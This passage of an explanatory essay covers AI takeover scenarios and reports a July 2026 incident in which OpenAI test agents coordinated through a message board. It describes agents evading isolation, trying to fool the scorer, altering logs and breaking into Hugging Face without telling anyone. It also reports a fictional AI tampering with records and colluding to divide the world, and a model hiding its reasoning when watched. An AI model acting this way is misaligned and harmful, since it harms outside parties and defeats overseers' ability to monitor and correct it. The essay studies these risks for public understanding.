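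The researchers in the slowdown ending do something like this. The isolated copies all give the same excuse, that their research is too complicated for people to understand. They can agree on this without contact because they think alike. But they fail when the researchers ask follow-up questions, because a detailed false story has to be arranged in advance. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents offers some real-world evidence on coordination. But even in the story, how far the copies act as one depends partly on whether people let them share a memory and talk in a code nobody else can read.

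### Would rival AIs check each other or make a deal?

One AI will find it harder to dominate if others are nearly as capable. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells AI 2027 with two changes. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back when people move against it. Kokotajlo admits in a comment that having Agent-4 quietly accept shutdown was a flaw in the original slowdown ending.

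Competition helps at first. The companies rush their models to market, and one model makes a change to hospital software that kills four patients, which gets the attention of the public and the government. A rival company also builds an aligned model, Elara-3, and the White House has it and Agent-4 examine each other. Elara-3 has the advantage of making true accusations, but Agent-4 is cleverer, has already tampered with its own records, and raises enough doubts about Elara-3 that human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president orders Agent-4 shut down anyway.

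By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has allied with China's leading AI, later called Deep-2. Agent-4 puts itself on the internet for anyone to download and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, offering to protect them from American domination. More than a dozen governments begin to use it, and some put it in charge of aiming their drones and missiles.

The two misaligned AIs still rate their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 per cent, so they propose a settlement. Deep-2 will get half of outer space and Agent-4 a quarter. Elara-3 will keep Earth and hold the last quarter for America and its allies. The two AIs prefer this because a fairly safe 75 per cent is worth much more to them than a 10 per cent chance of everything. The stronger side's motive is less obvious, but the scenario explains that Elara-3 cares about the people who would die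 in a war and its opponents do not. An AI that values human life is easier to threaten, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that good AIs will hold bad ones in check.

Neither side can trust the other to keep the bargain, so they jointly design a new AI to enforce it, as in both original endings. American leaders know the terms and agree to them, but everyone else hears only about an arms treaty. Humanity permanently loses three-quarters of its possible future, even though no single AI has taken over.

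Steven, the project member who wrote this version, first tried two other endings and found problems with both. He was surprised to end up so close to the original, and could not say whether that reflected the world or a lack of imagination. The story does at least show that a balance between AIs protects people only if one of the strong AIs is on their side and people can tell which one. If all the strong AIs are misaligned, they may check one another for a time, but they can also divide the world among themselves.

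### Drexler's services

All these stories assume that the most capable AI will be an agent with long-term plans. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, rejected that assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services. Each would do a bounded task with a limited budget and time, then stop. A translation service could translate far better than any human without wanting anything once the document was finished.

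Services can also do large jobs together. A city that wanted a railway might ask one service to propose routes, another to estimate costs and a third to criticize both answers, and the council would then choose. Drexler thought AI research itself could work this way, with some services proposing training methods and others testing them. Progress would speed up, perhaps enormously, but no AI would be improving itself. Developers could also make it hard for the services to collude by giving them different training, data and tasks.

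This undermines an early step in the takeover argument, because a system that is superhuman at its task but has no aim beyond it has little reason to resist shutdown or collect resources. Drexler claimed that nobody needs a superintelligent agent to get the benefits of advanced AI, though he did not deny that somebody could build one.

Before Drexler's report came out, the essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued against this approach in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that a system that chooses its own actions will beat one that only gives advice, because it acts faster and learns more by deciding what to try next. A city that plans its railway with AI services has to wait for its council, so a neighbouring city that lets an agent plan and build its railway may get trains first. The firm with human reviewers faced the same competitive pressure.

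Bounded services, which each stop when their task ends, can also be combined into a system that keeps pursuing its goals. For example, a program could keep a list of goals, call whichever service it needs, check the result and try again if the goal is unmet. An auditor who looked only at the individual services would miss the program's lasting aims.

The AI systems companies have built since 2019 fall between Branwen's and Drexler's pictures. One general model now translates, writes code and makes plans, and developers sell it as an agent because customers want long jobs done without supervision. Branwen's prediction has held up better in that respect. But much of the work still consists of separate tasks for separate customers, with a person setting the goal, which is closer to Drexler's picture. Drexler's report makes a good case that high capability does not by itself produce an actor.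 It is weaker as a forecast, because it depends on developers and their customers settling for services when agents are more profitable.

### Does the argument need a fast rise?

Bostrom argued that a singleton is more likely if AI improves quickly. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, the first project to get there would probably have no close competitor. If the same change took decades, several projects would probably be near the front at once. Even a project with a long lead may not use it to take over. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to take control of the world.

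AI Futures Project likewise expects its story to unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035, provided the rise is fast when it comes. Its dates have moved several times. In April 2025, its team thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match the best human coders, though their middle estimates were later. Around the beginning of 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they had put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight further change.

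The November change was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The team now gives a chance of between 35 and 65 per cent that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The biggest influence on their forecasts was an estimate by the evaluation group METR from inside Anthropic. On their reading, it implies that AI is already speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario's pace.

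Most of the team's simpler methods extend a recent trend along a line or curve, and together they put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a middle estimate of February 2027. That last date calls for caution because in August the most aggressive version of the same model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November, and Lifland and colleagues have not settled why it was wrong.

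Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. An AI could surpass every human researcher in that field and still need years to collect data in other fields. This matters for takeover because Agent-5's success depends on politics, diplomacy and weapons as well as programming. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but thinks any plan that needs longer than that is a bad one. Mowshowitz also reports that Christiano wants a pause and now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months at the current pace.

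A takeover by one AI seems to need either a fast rise or rivals that fail to notice what is happening. At ordinary research speed, a two-month lead is too small for one AI to take over the world. A takeover by many AIs doesn't need a fast rise, and the one in Christiano's second story builds up over years. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only a point beyond which people cannot correct a mistake, however slowly AI gets there. Still, speed makes every version worse because it leaves less time for a safety team to test a suspicious model or for a government to negotiate.

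The AI Futures Project proposes a way to gain that time. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway improvement, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040, after what Rodriguez and Cox call a cautious decade. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would advance slowly together, and Kokotajlo wants them to be open about everything except the weights, the numbers that make up a model. If the deal held, no company could turn a short lead into a decisive one. The deal would do less to prevent a handover like the one in the race ending, where people gave Agent-5 authority mostly because it was so good at the work.

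## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In the scenario *AI 2027*, copies of one AI work together without their developer's knowledge. Something like this happened in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to cooperate or to attack anyone outside the test they were taking.

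The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it, and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

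### From a request for help to an attack

On 7 July OpenAI restarted a set of tests that measure how well its models can break into software, launching tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to use a known weakness in a target program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Roughly a third of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 95 per cent of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

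Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a note asking for ideas in a place where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its reasoning. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. They exploited weaknesses in the software around them to get around their isolation, and to try to fool the scoring program and alter the records of their own actions.

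Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for every task. They could have submitted the flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had found them. But some of them had read the published description of the test, which requires agents to find each flag in the intended way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to disguise how they had found the flags.

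On 9 July the agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer became the main coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. On 10 July another agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that someone had left exposed online, and on 11 July it found a way to read files on one of the company's servers. The agents hoped to find records there that would show how the scorer worked. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined in. By 12 July they had run commands on dozens of servers and taken full control of one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack log of more than 17,000 events.

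At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, when a security alert led it to agents that had gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its staff connected this discovery to the Hugging Face break-in the next day.

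### Was the swarm a group agent?

Some of the agents called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective". They were a group agent in List and Pettit's sense only if the group had beliefs, aims and decisions of its own.

The agents shared an understanding of their situation that was partly wrong. An observer who knew only how OpenAI's scorer worked would have expected them to submit their flags and stop. Someone who also knew what the agents had read about the scorer could explain why they broke into Hugging Face. Treating the agents as having beliefs therefore passes Dennett's test, since it predicts what they did better than the real scoring rules do. But each agent held the mistaken belief separately, so this alone is not evidence of a group mind.

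The evidence on shared aims is more mixed. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and sort their reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the sorting closely.

| Main reasons for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
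| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Most of these are aims that many agents each had for themselves, much as every depositor at Northern Rock wanted their own savings. But some agents put the group's success ahead of their own. The group needed experiments that would probably end the run of whichever agent carried them out. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing its own test, and its experiment would raise the chances of 500 others by one percentage point each. If it volunteers, it gives up 0.02 expected passes and the others gain 5. An agent that cared only about its own task would refuse, yet several volunteered. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents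 with little budget left and pressured those that hesitated. Some still refused. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment later dropped its own because it judged the risk to its task too high.

Olcott (2026), in *AI for the Common Good?*, suggests that people might take a lesson about solidarity from the agents' cooperation. These agents had unusually little to lose by cooperating, though. One agent's pass did not reduce another's chance of passing, so they had no conflict of interest like that between a buyer and a seller. OpenAI also trains its models to work with other agents on some tasks, and it believes that the unauthorised cooperation began as a by-product of that training.

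The agents had clear roles. While it was active, the main coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents that received work often passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. During the attack, other coordinators sorted agents into separate "lanes".

Joint decisions were less reliable. The agents developed customs for managing what they shared, such as posting HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a plan. In one case, an agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get access, and the first dropped the idea. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead. Agents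 also complained that others ignored their requests to pause. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began signing messages cryptographically, but they signed only 429 of the roughly 63,000 text messages on the board.

Small teams on the board came close to being group agents for a few hours, because their members shared a plan and obeyed a rule for stopping it. The board as a whole had customs but no means of enforcing them. It was less organised than a company and more like a large volunteer project, in which people take on jobs and mostly defer to whoever seems to be in charge.

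### What outlasted the test

Nearly all the large projects on the board were meant to help pass one test, so the agents had no aim beyond it. But some of their work remained for other agents to find. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that the agents that broke into OpenAI's cluster had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but came from a separate test and found keys the swarm had left behind. A later group also found the message board and adopted its custom of signing messages.

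OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes since May, and on 4 July their activity crashed the system they were using. Staff erased the notes when they rebuilt it. Little more than a day after the tests restarted, new agents had set up two more boards for sharing notes, about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. The practice did not depend on any particular agent, as in Critch's agent-agnostic process. It recurred because the models still tended to leave notes for one another and the tests brought out that tendency. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

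This gives some support to a proposal in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind. Most safety research assumes that general intelligence will arrive as a single system. *Distributional AGI Safety* considers the possibility that it will arrive first in a group of more limited agents with different skills and tools. Together, these agents can do what none of them can do alone. If so, a developer could test each agent separately, find nothing alarming, and miss what the group can do.

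The board achieved things that its members probably could not have achieved alone. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can never learn how the scorer handles that answer, but other agents could find out afterwards. Wijk and colleagues doubt that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could have matched some of the board's results. But about 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one model, so the gain came mostly from numbers and shared notes, not from a mixture of skills. The agents also organised themselves for one narrow purpose, based on a mistake that no member of the board managed to correct. The board is good evidence that a group of agents can be more capable than any of its members, but weak evidence that a group can amount to a general intelligence.

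### How close was this to a takeover?

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that she had expected a few separate escapes and perhaps some stray notes. She knew of cases from six months earlier in which a single agent had edited a test to make it pass. Compared with those, she thinks this incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. After another jump of that size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, agents might try to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, which she expects them to be capable of by about the end of February 2027. The group could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's security, and might end up controlling the company as staff handed over more of their work.

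The figure of 50 per cent is an impression, as the words "feels like" indicate, and nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. The agents had no aim beyond the task and made no serious effort to hide from people, both of which the takeover stories require. They left tens of thousands of messages where OpenAI's staff could have read them. Cotra accepts that they were barely trying to be sneaky, but she thinks they could have hidden their actions if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scoring program. In that case there might have been no warning.

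The agents' failure to report the attack is more worrying than their secrecy. They often noted that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did. Some agents refused to take part and left, which did not protect anyone. In *AI 2027*, a plot among copies of an AI depends on none of them revealing it. None of the agents revealed the July 2026 attack, although nothing indicates that they had agreed to keep quiet.

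Agents might not need long-term aims to do lasting damage. Redwood Research argues that short-sighted AIs that coordinate could make a later takeover easier, for instance by leaving a permanent foothold inside an AI company or by spreading ideas that infect future models. The keys that one group left for another are a small example of leaving a foothold, and the passing of Sydney's character into later chatbots is a mild example of spreading ideas.

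In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected organisations to keep control of AI. They have since revised some of their views in response to this incident and others. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers during a model's development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

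They have kept the rest of their position. They regard the break-in as mainly a security failure that known control methods would have prevented, and they think companies would do more good by spending extra money on controlling agents than on aligning them. They also see support for their view that AI progress is gradual enough for society to react in time, because the misbehaviour was discovered while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm.

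OpenAI's own findings support the view that the break-in could have been prevented. The company had tools that read models' reasoning and raise an alarm, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of these tools would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved the tools after studying this incident. In later tests, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and software used with the public version of ChatGPT.

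The claim that society gets timely warnings is less secure, because a warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the crash in July did not grasp what was happening. The harm was small partly because Hugging Face had a security team that could respond. 80,000 Hours points out that a hospital or a bank with weaker defences might have suffered much more.

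In October, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) published a wider review of the evidence, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. It examined 19 studies of eight properties that an AI might need to escape human control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. The review judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Most of the studies pointed towards danger, but none was realistic enough to show reliably how a model would behave in the real world.

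The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the break-in. The break-in partly fills that gap because the victim and the damage were real. It is strong evidence of cheating to earn a better score. It also fits Bostrom and Omohundro's argument that different aims call for the same means, since two-thirds of the agents in the sample sought infrastructure or credentials for general use. But it is evidence against self-preservation, because some agents gave up their own runs for the group. An agent may have little reason to preserve itself if thousands of others can carry on the work.

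Uuk and colleagues also describe a scale that other researchers use to rate losses of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. The break-in falls near the bottom because people regained control within days of noticing and the damage was limited. OpenAI's staff failed to direct or stop the agents for over a week because they did not know what was going on, not because the agents could resist them. The review does not cover the slower losses of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because it excludes cases in which people themselves hand over decisions.

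### Does "rogue" let the company off?

Newspapers soon called the agents "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word humanizes software and obscures important issues. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues more generally that such metaphors misdirect public concern and derail regulation. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server, without cheating or hacking.

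Others suspect that OpenAI benefited from the drama. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called the company's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Hutchins also pointed out that hacking is a crime only if somebody does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack anyone. This could be another of List's responsibility gaps, because if only the software intended the attack, there may be nobody to charge.

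The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money accepts that OpenAI was negligent but doubts that the alarm is just hype, because a company takes a large risk when it tells customers and the government that its product might commit crimes. It also argues that negligence is the wrong focus, since better defences would not explain why the agents behaved as they did.

"Rogue" is a poor word for these agents because it suggests a rebellion. They were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, a passing score, by means it had forbidden. A commenter on Cotra's essay similarly suggested that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete the task. But Higgins goes too far in the other direction by mentioning only the faulty barriers, which alone cannot explain why some agents went through them and others turned back. The agents' instructions ruled out other methods, many agents wrote that what they were doing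 was out of bounds, and a few stopped for that reason.

Critics are right to worry that talk of AI's intentions will shift blame from companies, but a company can be to blame even if its AI has intentions. An employer can be liable for what an employee does on purpose, and a dog's owner for what the dog does. Whether or not the agents had aims, OpenAI trained the models, gave them impossible tasks, left its monitoring off and restarted the tests after the July crash. Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to state clearly that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and such a rule would not require a court to decide whether an agent acted on purpose.

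### Other incidents

The break-in was one of several. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and on 30 July reported three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies. It attributed the intrusions to an outside evaluator's faulty setup. By September, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Anthropic's total had risen to four and Meta had reported one case. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) adds Google's announcement that Gemini had unknowingly hacked three companies in May. At the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented several human identities to persuade a volunteer programmer to approve malicious code. OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software,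 and had made roughly 17,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki. The wiki case is the most similar to the July break-in, because agents used the wiki as a message board too. In most of the other cases, a single agent seems to have continued its task after reaching the real internet.

### What the break-in changed

Some consequences are clearly linked to the incident. OpenAI locked away the research model, paused some of its training, and was still holding back its largest planned run in late August. Thirty House Democrats sent the company 23 questions. Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and called the decision to continue testing "reckless". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited the incident when they announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Over 100 companies signed a call for joint defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, though it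 contained no binding commitments.

The break-in is less clearly linked to the best-known letter. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who used the same phrase in an essay in September. The letter may have been in preparation before the news broke, since a week is a short time to collect so many names. Even if it was, the incident gave readers a recent example of what the signatories feared.

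By September, the break-in's effect on public concern about AI is hard to separate from that of other events. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* credits that month's debate to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha names both the break-in and the resignation as triggers. In a YouGov poll published on 14 September, half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. Coxon had resigned days earlier, so the poll cannot show how much the break-in contributed.

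The agents had no view on bills in Congress or on the speed of AI development, and a slowdown would not have helped them pass their test. But an event can change history even when nobody involved is trying to. The depositors at Northern Rock wanted only their savings, yet their actions led to a parliamentary inquiry and a government guarantee.

Unlike the depositors, the agents made choices that help explain the event. If they had wanted only to finish their tasks honestly, or had believed that a correct flag was enough, they would have had no reason to break into Hugging Face, even with the same impossible tasks and weak barriers. They were actors in this modest sense for those few days. Their aims explain much less about what happened afterwards, when legislators, company staff and journalists decided what the break-in meant.

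Those decisions depended on people finding out about the break-in. OpenAI's agents had been editing the German wiki in May and June, and Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, but neither case affected public debate at the time because hardly anyone knew about them. Hugging Face detected its intruders and announced the attack while OpenAI was still unaware of it. If Hugging Face had kept quiet and OpenAI had treated the alert of 19 July as a private security problem, the 1,200 agents might have changed very little.

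## AI companies automating their own research

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were ignoring their instructions, but AI companies also openly ask their models to help build better ones. Competition pushes the companies to do this, as it pushes the firms in Critch's production web to automate. The models that do this work could influence what later models are like.

### How much of the work Claude does

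In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

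The first figure is a share of code, which is a poor guide to who had the ideas. If a researcher thought for a week, changed one line of a training program, and then had Claude write a thousand lines to test the change, Claude would have written nearly all the code for the researcher's idea.

The 26 per cent figure comes closer to measuring who was in charge, but Anthropic obtained it by having its own models rate the work. The figure depends on how leading a project is defined, and a Claude model may overrate Claude's role. If the same raters judged both months, the rise since February is more informative than the level, because any such bias would have inflated the February figure too.

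Supervision has also become harder. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it. An engineer who spent 20 minutes a day checking code in 2024 would need 15 hours to check 45 times as much with the same care. In practice, engineers must either check a small part of the code or let other AI systems check it.

### How much faster the research goes

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and had access to staff and to results from unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be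 anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

METR relied partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, an index that used to gain 10 points a year would now gain 19. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and very roughly attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. In the example, AI would account for about 7 of the 9 extra points.

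Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures are compatible. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and staff spend 50 of them working and 50 waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. If they work 12 times as fast, their part takes about 4 days, but the project still takes 54. METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence because they came from informal polls that people answered with little effort.

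In that example, the wait for chips would stop the project from ever going more than twice as fast. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle of this kind in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding. Its estimate could be too high, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

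Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other companies how to go faster.

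### Could the models do the research alone?

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI can automate AI research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

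The first two models also overstated their results. A company that let such a model judge its own experiments could wrongly believe it was making progress, which is another reason to be cautious about the 26 per cent figure.

Epoch AI's result is compatible with METR's. A model that cannot invent a good training method may still save a researcher weeks of programming. McCandlish reports that METR also thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But Epoch AI tested one kind of invention, with less advanced models than Anthropic's researchers had by October.

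### Who decides what to build?

When an engineer asks Claude for code, the engineer has already decided what the code should do. Another company's model with the same skills would produce much the same program, so in this role Claude is part of a structural force. The main exception would be a model that hid something in code nobody had time to read.

Choosing experiments gives an AI more influence. Suppose a team has 100 ideas and enough chips to test five. If Claude cuts the list to ten and the researchers choose five of those, the researchers make the final choice, but Claude has rejected 90 ideas and they have rejected five. If Claude tended to rank research on monitoring AI too low, the next model might be harder to monitor even though nobody chose that outcome. The team could check for this by having people, or another company's model, review a sample of the 90. The Indian Express reports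 that human researchers remain in control for now and use AI largely as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

Anthropic's leaders still set the company's direction. They decide when to train a model and whether to release it, and they judge whether the company's own safety rules apply. One of those rules sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. METR also found that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. On 10 November, five days after METR published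 its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

### Why worried leaders keep going

Competition limits what these leaders can do with their authority. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) explains that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release better models and draw away its customers, investors and researchers. Even if every company thinks a slowdown would be safer, none wants to go first. OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 so it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

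OpenAI later paused its largest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, was very good at hacking. Testers found that Astra recognized about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

A company leader who fears AI can still have a reason to keep building it. RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), imagines someone who thinks AI has about an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if their own company builds it quickly, but only 60 per cent if a rival does. On these estimates, stopping alone would double the chance of disaster from 20 to 40 per cent. But every leader can make the same calculation, assuming their own company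 is the careful one, and they cannot all be right. They might all prefer a joint slowdown and still race until they get one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tries to use competition to spread safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people who pursue their own interests in a market can benefit everyone.

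Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If even Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the safety improvements don't justify the race to superintelligence.

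In September 2026, Amodei asked for a change in the race itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons, AI's growing role in building AI and the break-in at Hugging Face. He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

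1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic could take the first step alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon promised similar access, which suggests that one company's choice can change what another does. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk also expressed support, though Musk's answer was only three words, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The later steps depend on governments, and Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China dismissed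 the essay as a "Cold War playbook".

### What a six-week delay can change

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. These are effects of a decision that a different chief executive might not have made.

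The effect on the pace of AI is much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one stage of training but did not stop its research, so its staff can keep improving existing models and preparing a better training run for January.

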